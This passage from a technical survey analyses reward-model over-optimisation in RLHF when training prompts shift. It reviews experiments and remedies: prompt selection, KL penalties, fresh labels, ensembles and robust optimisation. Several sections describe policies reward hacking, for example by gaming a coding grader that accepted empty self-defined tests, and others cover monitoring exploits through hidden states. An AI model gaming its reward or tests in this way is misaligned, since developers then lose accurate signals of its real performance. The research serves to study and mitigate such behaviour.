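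Programs scored the responses where possible, for instance by running code. A generative reward model scored the rest by comparing each response with a reference, on a scale where 0.5 means equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a correct answer. For other tasks, a Bradley-Terry reward model picked the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model as the reference.

With the extra prompts, the smaller policy scored 37.7 overall on the team's test set, the same as a baseline trained on only the original million prompts. The policy's score peaked near step 3,500 and then gradually fell. It scored slightly higher than the baseline on coding (51.6 against 50.9) but lower on out-of-distribution tasks (39.0 against 40.5).

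About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5. Shen and colleagues read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were exploits and worse than the references. Exploits were more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

Beating the reference on 90% of prompts is suspicious in itself. The team estimates that RLHF improves a policy about as much as picking the best of five responses from the fine-tuned model, so a trained policy should roughly tie with references chosen in a similar way. But the team does not report how many exploits it found or give a matching score distribution for the original prompts. The inspection therefore shows that exploits were present, but not that they were more common on the new prompts.

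Five million more prompts might have brought little improvement even without exploits. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that adding computation to RLHF has diminishing returns. The run also may not have used all the prompts. It would have needed more than 1,700 new ones per step to get through six million by step 3,500. If it used fewer, the main effect of the extra prompts was to cut the original ones to a sixth of the mixture.

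### Keeping the lowest-scoring prompts

Shen and colleagues responded with a selection method they call Pre-PPO:

1. Score responses to the new prompts with the generative reward model.
2. Normalise the scores within each domain, because typical scores differ between, say, mathematics and creative writing.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000.
4. Add them to the original million and train again.

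The researchers selected prompts with the smaller model and used the same prompts for the larger one. They also changed the training order, starting with coding prompts, then phasing in mathematics and finally the full mixture. The table compares the baseline with a run that used both changes.

| Evaluation | Policy size | Original prompts | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test set | 25 billion | 37.7 | 38.8 |
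| First test set | 150 billion | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Harder test set | 25 billion | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Harder test set | 150 billion | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Human ratings | 150 billion | 64.4 | 67.6 |

The gains are small but consistent. The overall gain in human ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but among the five skills only science and mathematics reached significance. For each method, the team used the checkpoint up to step 4,000 that scored best on the first test set, so the table compares the runs at their peaks and doesn't show any later decline.

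Most of the improvement came from selecting prompts. On the harder test set, selection alone raised the larger policy's score from 34.0 to 35.1, and the new training order added another 0.3. The smaller policy did about as well with the selected prompts as with the original ones until step 2,000. After that, the run with selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000, while the baseline levelled off.

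Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made overall performance worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce, but going from 10% to 50% both raised the average score of the added prompts and reduced the original prompts from 67% of the combined set to 29%. A run with a random 10% of the new prompts would have helped separate these effects, but the team doesn't report one.

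The type of scorer also seems to have mattered. Where programs checked the answers, test scores rose throughout training. Where the generative reward model scored them, test scores rose until about step 2,800 if it had a correct answer for comparison and until about step 2,100 if it didn't, and then they fell. These groups also contain different tasks, so the scorer may not explain the whole difference. The results for mathematics are unclear, because the team lists mathematics both among the skills that rose and fell in the first run and among those that improved steadily.

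A further test suggests that the selection helped mainly by removing open-ended prompts. When the team put the rejected mathematics and logic prompts back, performance improved slightly. The prompts that hurt performance were apparently creative-writing and role-play requests, especially those for which five sampled responses differed greatly in wording. Shen and colleagues think learning such coarse differences early reduces the variety of a policy's responses and makes finer distinctions harder to learn later. The policy's creative writing did stay more varied with the selected prompts.

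### What a low score can mean

Shen and colleagues did not measure how much the newly collected prompts differed from the training data of either the reward model or the policy. Some of the coding problems may have closely resembled problems in both models' training data, so the first run does not establish that the new prompts were a distribution shift for either model.

The selection is inconclusive because a prompt can get a low score for several reasons. The prompt may be hard, so that the policy's responses really are worse than the reference, which is how Shen and colleagues interpret it. It may resemble the reward model's training data, so that the reward model detects exploits and gives them low scores. Or the reference may be unusually good, which lowers the score of every response to that prompt. Normalising by domain removes average differences between domains but not differences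 between prompts within a domain.

A prompt's average score also doesn't show whether the reward model ranks the responses correctly. Suppose a good answer scores 0.4 and an exploit 0.2 on one prompt, and the scores are reversed on another. Both prompts average 0.3 and could pass the selection, but only training on the second teaches the policy to exploit the reward model.

If low scores do indicate hard prompts, the result seems to conflict with the argument that exploits spread where good responses are scarce. The way the prompts were selected may explain the conflict. It is unclear whether the scored responses came from the policy before or after the first run. If they came from after it, any prompt on which the policy had learned a successful exploit would have scored high, and the selection would have removed that prompt even if it was hard.

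ByteDance later used a similar filter for a different reason. For the reasoning model in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the company dropped open-ended prompts whose reward had risen by more than a set amount while it trained an earlier model. It explained that such prompts may be too simple or already abundant in the data. In its experiments, over-optimising them narrowed the range of responses the policy explored and lowered performance. On this account, a large gain in reward suggests that a prompt is familiar, whereas prompt shift would suggest that it is unfamiliar. The newer filter has a clear advantage because a rise in score is unaffected by any constant the reward model adds to the score of every response to a prompt.

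### A reward model trained on dialogue and used on forum questions

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a definite change of prompts in a smaller experiment, reported in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful dialogues, then used these models to train policies on questions from two Reddit forums, one about baking and one about academic life. The policies started from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They used SteamSHP, a preference model trained on both the dialogues and Reddit data, in place of the true reward.

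One reward model, trained on the full dialogue dataset, picked the preferred response in 62% of test dialogues. Another, trained on only 2% of the dataset (1,525 comparisons), did so in 53%, barely better than guessing. On the forum questions, severe reward hacking occurred mainly with the more accurate reward model. The policy received high proxy reward for responses that SteamSHP scored as low quality.

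On dialogue prompts, training against a reward model fitted to the full dataset had raised the average SteamSHP score slightly, from 0.919 to 0.932. This contrast is the most direct evidence here that changing the prompts can make a useful reward model exploitable.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that the weaker reward model caused less hacking because it couldn't optimise the policy effectively. This is plausible, since a reward model with near-chance accuracy gives the policy little consistent signal to learn from, whereas a more accurate one has a stronger effect on whatever behaviour it rewards, good or bad. So the result doesn't mean that less preference data makes training safer.

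The experiment can't separate the reward model's errors from the policy's. The policy had also learned from the dialogues, so the forum questions were probably unfamiliar to both models. In their other tests with 2% of the data, Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the smaller sample too. If they did the same here, the two runs differed in both the policy and the reward model. Even the better reward model was weak on the kind of prompt it was trained on, and SteamSHP is also a learned scorer.

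In the same paper, Zhai and colleagues propose replacing the separate reward model with the fine-tuned model, which judges pairs of the policy's responses. This method did not lead to over-optimisation on the forum questions. They credit the use of comparisons instead of scores, but their judge was also more accurate than the reward model on the dialogues (70% against 62%), which could explain some of the difference.

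### Reward models that worked in another language

A change of language did less harm than a move from dialogues to baking questions. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve policies in another. They tested summarisation in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling for summaries, but only best-of-n for dialogue because reinforcement learning had not worked on that dataset.

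The measure of success was how often a judge preferred the improved output to the fine-tuned model's, so 50% means no improvement. With some language pairs, people preferred the improved output more than 70% of the time. For summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as judge, best-of-n won 58.8% of comparisons on average across all 30 pairings of different languages. Translating the preference data and training a new reward model on it did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

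A reward model trained on another language sometimes even did better than one trained on the policy's own. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model may score particular words too highly in the language it was trained on. A policy writing in that language could learn to exploit this by using those words, but a policy writing in another language would rarely produce them, so changing the language would remove the exploit.

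The direct evidence that reward models rely on particular words is weak. If they do, a simple formula based on word counts should predict their scores better in their own language than in others. It did, but only slightly, explaining 65% of the variation in scores compared with 63% in other languages.

Wu and colleagues could not predict which pairs of languages would work well. A reward model's accuracy in the new language was almost unrelated to its usefulness there (rank correlation of about 0.1). The Vietnamese reward model was barely more accurate than always giving the most common verdict, but reinforcement learning with it improved English summaries more than with any other reward model. Similarity between languages didn't predict success either.

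They also found no clear relation between win rates and KL divergence, and no over-optimisation, though the training may have been too mild to cause it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward model can usefully guide a policy in another language, but weaker evidence that it remains reliable there under strong optimisation.

The policies in these tests had already learned the task in the target language. When Wu and colleagues replaced the original demonstrations with ones machine-translated from another language, best-of-n results became much worse. Translating the original demonstrations into another language and back did much less damage, so translation errors were not the main reason. The main reason was probably differences in content and style, such as news reports in one language's data and how-to articles in another's. Reinforcement learning results got only slightly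 worse, except in a few runs that broke down. The prompts in the main experiments were therefore out of distribution mostly for the reward model, while the policy could produce good responses.

### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a shift in difficulty. They trained a policy and a reward model on only the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward model judged each step of a solution. They then trained the policy further, either on easy prompts alone or on prompts from all five levels.

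| Method | Training prompts | Correct on easy problems | Correct on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Easy | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO | Easy | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO | All | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO | Easy | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO | All | 49.6% | 10.7% |

With PPO, adding hard prompts seemed to help slightly, but the two runs also differed in their reward. The run on easy prompts used only a check of the final answer, while the run on all prompts also used the reward model. In iterative DPO, the policy generates responses, the scorer ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Both iterative DPO runs used the reward model, and adding hard prompts left the policy worse on hard problems than it had been after fine-tuning.

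These differences are small in absolute terms. The test contains about 260 hard problems, so PPO's gain over fine-tuning is about three problems and the loss with iterative DPO is about eleven. The loss could come from exploitation or simply from the policy learning from wrong rankings. Sun and colleagues also chose checkpoints by accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems with known answers, which would tend to stop a run before much over-optimisation appeared. Without such a set, a developer might not notice the decline.

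### Why some changes of prompt do little harm

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) compared reward models trained in one domain with reward models trained directly on the test domain. They measured how well these models judged text, without training any policies. The figures for language and formality are averages over three Reddit forums.

| Change from training to test | Trained on the original domain | Trained on the test domain |
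|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% accuracy | 66% accuracy |
| Formal text to ordinary forum posts | 67% accuracy | 73% accuracy |
| Short arguments to full student essays | 0.52 correlation | 0.86 correlation |

Changing the language did little harm, which agrees with the small effect of translated prompts in LeVine and colleagues' test. Moving to full essays did far more harm, probably because an essay's grade depends on qualities that a short argument can't have, such as organisation. The harm depends more on whether the same features still make an answer good than on how different the prompts look.

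Wu and Choudhury express part of this idea as a bound. Let $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ be the average probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong verdict in the original and new domains. Then

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T),$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the score can change between similar examples. The last factor is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of examples, which is the least average distance that one set has to move to match the other. Unlike the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{prompt}}$, it can be small even if the labelled data contain no prompts from the new domain.

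Their method, called DIAL, tries to reduce this distance. One part of the network learns to tell the two domains apart, while the rest learns representations that make this difficult. DIAL needs unlabelled text from the new domain but no new judgements. In the language test, it raised average accuracy to 66%, level with training on the new languages. On essays, it reached a correlation of only 0.58.

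The bound can hold only if similar examples favour the same responses, and Zhou and Li's test showed that prompts on the same subject may favour different ones. Translation seldom reverses a preference, though Wu and colleagues expect worse transfer on tasks where standards differ between cultures.

A shift that makes one exploit harmless may leave another intact. A policy that writes in Spanish gains little from a reward model's bias towards certain English words, but it can still exploit a bias towards long answers, which applies in any language. The dialogue reward models in Wu and colleagues' experiments agreed with a rule based only on length in 72.6% of test cases, compared with the 56.6% expected from unrelated judges of the same accuracy.

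## Identifying the kind of failure and choosing a remedy

When a policy starts earning high scores with bad answers, the right remedy depends on which of four failures is responsible. The failures differ in when they appear, which prompts they affect and how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

| Failure | When it appears | Prompts affected | KL divergence | Effect of more preference labels |
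|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of covered error | From the first updates, growing gradually | All, including familiar ones | Any above zero | More of the same labels average out noise but don't fix a reward model of the wrong form |
| Response drift | Usually after a period of real improvement | All, including familiar ones | Higher, with no fixed threshold | Labels on current responses help; labels on early responses may not |
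| Reward model weak on the new prompts | From the first updates | Mainly the new ones | Near zero and above | Labels on the new prompts help; labels on familiar ones help little |
| Policy weak on the new prompts | As training makes exploits more common | Mainly the new ones | Low to moderate, often higher than on familiar prompts | Labels can lower the scores of exploits but can't supply good answers |

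The KL column is only a rough guide. In the illustration where good responses start at 40% on a familiar prompt and 1% on an unfamiliar one, the same penalty lets the policy move 0.7 nats on the familiar prompt and 1.7 on the unfamiliar one. Failures on new prompts can also spread to old ones because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so the contrast between old and new prompts is clearest early in a run.

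If true reward falls on familiar prompts too, the new prompts are probably not the main cause. Independent judges can help separate covered error from drift by comparing pairs of responses to familiar prompts, some pairs from the reference policy and some from the current one. If the reward model agrees with the judges equally often on both sets, drift is unlikely. Slightly lower agreement on the current policy's pairs is only weak evidence of drift, because a trained policy's responses are often closer in quality and harder to rank.

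If the failure occurs only on the new prompts, a developer can test both the policy and the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. The reference policy answers a sample of new and familiar prompts, and judges rate the answers. The share of good answers measures the policy, and the reward model's accuracy is how often it ranks a pair of answers the way the judges do. With 300 pairs from new prompts and 300 from familiar ones, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a ten-point gap would stand out. The check would still miss rare exploits, so it is worth repeating partway through the run.

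The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples from the region the policy is exploring. It suggests tracking KL divergence or the disagreement among several reward models, though neither is a good substitute for those labels.

When true performance can be measured, its gain per unit of reward is also informative. Yao and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about charts, rewarding only the format of its output. Reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. The gain in accuracy per unit of reward was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account.

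The policy's internal states may offer another signal. Huang and colleagues hand-sorted responses to 100 prompts into exploits and normal answers. The policy's internal states were more similar within each group (an average similarity of 0.67 among exploits and 0.75 among normal answers) than between the two groups (0.45). A monitor built on this difference might catch known exploits, but it wouldn't show which model was at fault.

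### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment could separate the two prompt-related failures by independently varying whether developers train the reward model on preference labels for the new prompts and whether they first fine-tune the policy on demonstrations for those prompts. Judges who had no part in training the reward model would then score all four runs at equal KL divergence.

A small calculation shows what each cause predicts. Suppose 5% of the policy's initial responses to a new prompt are exploits. A policy that knows the subject also gives good answers 20% of the time, and one that doesn't gives them 1% of the time. The reward model scores good answers 1 and ordinary poor ones 0. It scores exploits 0.5 if it is as accurate as on familiar prompts, and 1 if it is weak on the new ones. Labels repair a weak reward model, fine-tuning repairs a weak policy, and neither has any other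 effect. If the penalty lets each policy move exactly 1 nat from its starting point, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives these shares of exploits:

| What is weak on the new prompts | Neither remedy | Labels only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 18% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| Policy | 20% | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Both models | 49% | 20% | 18% | 4% |

Without a remedy, a weak reward model and a weak policy lead to almost the same amount of exploitation, 18% and 20%, so they can be told apart only by how they respond to the remedies. When both models are weak, either remedy cuts exploitation by more than half, so a remedy that works doesn't prove that its target was the only cause. If the failure is instead response drift or covered error, all four runs should exploit the reward model about equally, and about as much as they do on familiar prompts.

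Real labels would have wider effects than the calculation assumes. They might teach the reward model to reject an exploit that had become common only because the policy could not produce better responses. A control run with the same number of extra labels on familiar prompts would show how much of the benefit comes from labelling new prompts. The fine-tuned policies need a similar control with demonstrations on familiar prompts. The labelled responses should come from both the original and the fine-tuned policy, since otherwise the reward model would be more accurate for one than the other.

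Comparing runs at equal KL also requires measuring each run's divergence from its own reference policy, because fine-tuning moves the policy before reinforcement learning begins. An average over all prompts can also hide a large shift on some of them. If new prompts make up 10% of the mixture, a policy that has moved 8 nats on them and 0.5 on the rest has an average divergence of only 1.25 nats.

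Some published experiments cover parts of this design. The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues come closest to the reward-model half. In those runs, reward models trained on other prompts led to worse policies. They found an even stronger effect when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, so the base model should stay fixed across the four runs. On the policy side, the cross-language experiments found much worse best-of-n results when the original demonstrations were replaced with ones translated from another language. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) crossed extra fine-tuning with three sources of responses but kept the prompts the same, so it tested a mismatch in responses rather than prompt shift.

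### The KL penalty does not register prompt shift

At the first step of reinforcement learning the policy is identical to the reference policy, so its KL divergence is zero on every prompt. This holds whether annotators labelled thousands of similar prompts or none. The chain rule for KL divergence shows what the penalty leaves out. If the reference policy wrote the labelled responses, the divergence between the prompt-response pairs in reinforcement learning and those in the reward model's data is

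$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}}) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{label}})}_{\text{prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]}_{\text{responses}}$$

The penalty contains only the response term. In the earlier example, where rare prompts rise from 5% of the labelled data to 50% of the reinforcement learning prompts, the prompt term is 0.83 nats throughout training. Adding it to the penalty would not affect training, because it doesn't depend on the policy and so its gradient is zero.

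Later in the run, KL divergence also can't distinguish prompts where true reward is rising from prompts where it is falling. Suppose scores and true rewards are jointly normal with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.7 on familiar prompts and −0.2 on new ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy moves 2 nats on both kinds of prompt, but true reward rises by 1.4 on the familiar prompts and falls by 0.4 on the new ones. With equal numbers of each, average true reward rises by 0.5, so a developer who watched only the averages would think the run was successful.

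A strong penalty still limits the damage on new prompts, but it limits improvement on familiar ones just as much. Wang, Tian and colleagues call keeping the policy near a trusted reference "a central mitigation" in their survey. That is reasonable for response drift, but under prompt shift the reward model may already misjudge the reference policy's own answers. Tang and colleagues likewise point out that mismatched prompts and mismatched policies have different causes and need different remedies.

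Other safeguards based on the original data have a similar limit. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses the supervised fine-tuning loss to restrain preference training and proves a guarantee for the result. The guarantee extends to new prompts only if

$$\sup_x \frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)} < \infty,$$

where $d_0$ is the original distribution of prompts and $d_1$ the new one. In the example this ratio is 10, but it is infinite if the original data contain none of the new prompts.

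### What a stronger penalty costs

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of restraining a policy whose reward had a known loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO. The grader accepted any solution that passed the real tests, but it also accepted any solution that defined its own test function if that function ran without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution.

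During training, each problem followed a system prompt, a fixed instruction to act as an expert programmer. The ordinary KL penalty discouraged divergence from the original model when this prompt was present. Zhao and colleagues' method, persona-preserving regularisation, instead penalised divergence when the prompt was absent. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05.

| Training | Accuracy with the training prompt | Accuracy with no system prompt | Hacking rate with the training prompt |
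|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 43.3% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under all four system prompts tested. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a stronger ordinary penalty works largely by preventing useful change. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that a token-by-token penalty reduces reward hacking considerably but limits what the policy can learn.

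The result on hacking is clear, but the loss of accuracy is less certain. With the training prompt, accuracy under the two penalties differed by 3.5 points, or about five of the 150 held-out problems, and the standard deviations across runs were 1.8 and 3.8 points. Zhao and colleagues also varied the weight of their own penalty from 0.01 to 1, but their tables include only one weight for the ordinary penalty. A smaller weight might have stopped the hacking with less loss of accuracy. Because the loophole was in a program and was available on every problem, the experiment shows the loss of accuracy from a KL penalty in general and does not test prompt shift.

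### Fresh preference labels

Collecting new preference labels on the policy's current responses to the new prompts addresses both a weak reward model and response drift. Covering the new prompts helps with the first problem, and covering current responses helps with the second. For example, when training Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected preferences in weekly batches and gathered comparisons from the latest version of the policy before each new round of training.

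Adding a modest number of labels where they are scarce can improve coverage considerably. Suppose the labelled data in the same example consist of 100,000 pairs. Adding 18,750 pairs on rare prompts raises their share of the labels from 5% to 20% and lowers $C_{\text{prompt}}$ from 2.29 to 1.25, whereas adding the same number in the original proportions leaves it at 2.29. Tang and colleagues conclude more generally that preference data help in two ways, by reducing the reward model's error and by bringing its data closer to what the policy produces, but they don't derive a rule for how many labels to collect.

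The work on conservative reward models suggests that better data coverage doesn't guarantee more accurate scores on subjects that were rare in pretraining. More labels on the initial policy's responses may not fix the errors caused by drift, so Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons.

The main burden of collecting new labels is people's time. *MetaRM* (2024) describes continuous collection as demanding in both resources and time, and Huang and colleagues consider full retraining at every step impractical because of the computation it requires. Waiting too long is also a risk. The 2023 survey of open problems warns that errors become hard to correct once the policy has stopped producing varied responses, since annotators can only choose between the responses they receive. If collecting labels is not feasible, leaving out the suspect prompts, as ByteDance's selection did, avoids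 the problem, but the policy is then not trained on them.

Several methods try to keep a reward model current without new human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) trains a policy, retrains the reward model using that policy's outputs, and then trains the policy again. *MetaRM* uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well to new data, to restore the reward model's ability to tell apart responses from a changed policy. Wu and Choudhury applied DIAL during PPO, repeatedly adapting the reward model from the old labelled responses to the policy's newest ones. True reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on a separate test set. All three methods mainly address drift. Unlabelled responses don't show how a new prompt changes what makes an answer good.

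### Fine-tuning on the new prompts first

Demonstrations act on a weak policy by giving reinforcement learning some good responses to reinforce. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, explained part of the benefit before most current training methods existed. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the policy's parameters. They proved that its size on a prompt has the limit

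$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\big\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3},$$

where $V$ is the policy's average reward on prompt $x$, $L$ is the length of a response, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. $\mathrm{STD}(x)$ is the standard deviation of reward among the policy's responses. If nearly all responses are equally bad, the standard deviation is close to zero and training barely changes the policy on that prompt, however much room there is for improvement.

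Sampling more responses does not remove the problem. In small classification tasks where Razin and colleagues could compute the gradient exactly, reinforcement learning was still extremely slow on such inputs, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while the time supervised fine-tuning needs grows at most as fast as $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$. Cutting the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ by 100 but only doubles $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$.

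Their largest practical gain came on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, and fine-tuning on demonstrations first raised this to 0.537. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all did worse than the default settings. Fine-tuning on only 1% of the inputs, for 40% of the usual steps, was enough to reach 96% of the reward that followed full fine-tuning.

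These experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback, and they measured slow learning, not exploitation. With a learned reward model, the gradient rarely vanishes but can follow the reward model's errors. In the earlier example, where errors are equally large on every prompt, increasing the share of good responses from 1% to 20% raises the share of score variation that reflects quality from about 4% to 39%. Fine-tuning should therefore reduce exploitation as well as speed up learning, but this prediction still needs a direct test with a learned reward model.

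Fine-tuning requires writing or generating demonstrations and checking them for exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating in only 1.2% of the examples was enough to introduce cheating in several models. Fine-tuning also leaves the reward model unchanged, so if the reward model scores an exploit above good answers, a competent policy can still learn the exploit, though more slowly.

### Reward model ensembles

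An ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. The simplest version averages their scores. Another, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, also subtracts a charge for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score, $r_i$ the score from model $i$, and $\lambda$ the price of disagreement.

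Ensembles reduce errors that differ between the models. If true reward and error both have variance 1, half of a high score from a single model is error, on average. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.25, so 80% of a high score reflects quality. But reward models trained on the same comparisons share many errors. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, four models raise the share that reflects quality to only 62%, and no number of models can raise it above 67%. A penalty for disagreement doesn't catch shared errors either, because if every model has learned to reward apologies, the models agree and the penalty is zero.

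For the same reason, ensembles may not protect reliably against errors on unfamiliar prompts. Disagreement between the reward models may rise on these prompts, but models that share a pretrained base and a dataset could also make the same errors. Some disagreement is harmless because it comes from an arbitrary constant added to all of a model's scores for a prompt. Subtracting each model's average score for that prompt before measuring disagreement removes this effect.

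An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run the reward model by the number of members. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported a benefit, but a more recent comparison with other methods was less favourable.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

That comparison comes from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026). Robust optimisation replaces the single reward estimate with a set of plausible ones and optimises for the worst of them. In the version the paper uses for training, the true rewards of all the responses to a prompt may differ from the scores by up to $\delta$ in total.

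Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. The worst case takes the whole budget $\delta$ away from the policy's most probable response, so the method penalises concentration on any one response, whatever its score. The new method minimises worst-case regret, the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same plausible rewards. For one prompt, with $\hat r_i$ the score of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability, the two objectives are

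$$\max_\pi\;\sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i - \delta\max_i \pi_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\;\sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i - \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big)$$

With a budget of 2 and three responses scoring 2, 1 and 0, ordinary maximisation always gives the first response. Standard robust optimisation gives the first 50% of the time and the second 50%. The regret version gives the first 75% of the time and the second 25%.

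Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that the regret version earns at least as much true reward as the standard one whenever the scores rank the responses correctly. The advantage can reverse when the ranking is wrong, as when a reward model misranks answers to unfamiliar prompts. For example, if the first response is an exploit with a true reward of 0 and the second is a good answer with a true reward of 1, the regret version earns 0.25 and the standard version earns 0.5.

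During training, the method adds a bonus to each sampled response's score. It needs no extra model and almost no extra computation, because the policy has already computed the probabilities it uses. The test used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, and a larger reward model as the gold standard. The table shows improvements over the initial policy at the point where gold reward peaked, averaged over five seeds.

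| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 nats |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 nats |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 nats |
| Ensemble, charge for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 nats |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 nats |
| Regret version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 nats |

The regret version did best, and both ensembles did worse than GRPO with one reward model. But Wang, Liu and Blanchet used the gold model to set the initial budget and tune the method's other settings, which gave it some advantage when they evaluated it with the same model. Comparing methods by peak reward also assumes that a developer knows when to stop training. An ensemble that lowers the peak but prevents a later collapse would look worse in this comparison than it might be in practice.

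The method is better suited to response drift than to prompt shift. Its budget for each prompt is

$$\delta(x) = \delta_0 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

which equals $\delta_0$ on every prompt at the first step. The budget thus has the same gap as the KL penalty, and the experiment drew its training and test prompts from one distribution. A developer could set a larger $\delta_0$ for new prompts after comparing the reward model with independent judgements there. With a very large budget, the policy approaches a uniform choice among responses, so caution alone can't produce good answers where the scores contain little information.

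### Updating the reward model from the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues' Real-Time Aligned Reward Model (R2M) also targets response drift. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which are its internal states at each token. The method adds two operations to each training step:

1. When scoring a response, a small attention module picks out relevant information from the policy's final-layer hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation. The original representation has all of the weight at first, and its share gradually falls to a minimum of 60% or 70%.
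2. After the policy update, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a new preference pair. Training on these pairs updates only the attention module and the final scoring layer. An added term in the loss widens the differences between scores within a group.

The results are win rates. For dialogue, they come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers and corrects for length.

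| Method | Dialogue, LLaMA 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| RLOO, updating only the scoring layer | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise lowered the dialogue result to 25.4%, below that of the fixed reward model. The method also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% in the LLaMA run, without new labels. Huang and colleagues report only a small increase in memory use and running time, because most of the reward model stays frozen.

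Training a reward model on its own scores can reduce performance. In the summarisation experiments, updating only the scoring layer this way cut the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. R2M avoided that loss, but its labels also come from the reward model's own scores. Huang and colleagues argue that adding a term to widen score differences is safe because random errors cancel on average. However, a consistent preference for padding would not cancel, and the added term would strengthen it.

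The dialogue experiments used UltraFeedback prompts both to train the policy and to test the reward model's accuracy, so they don't show whether R2M helps with prompts that the reward model handles badly.
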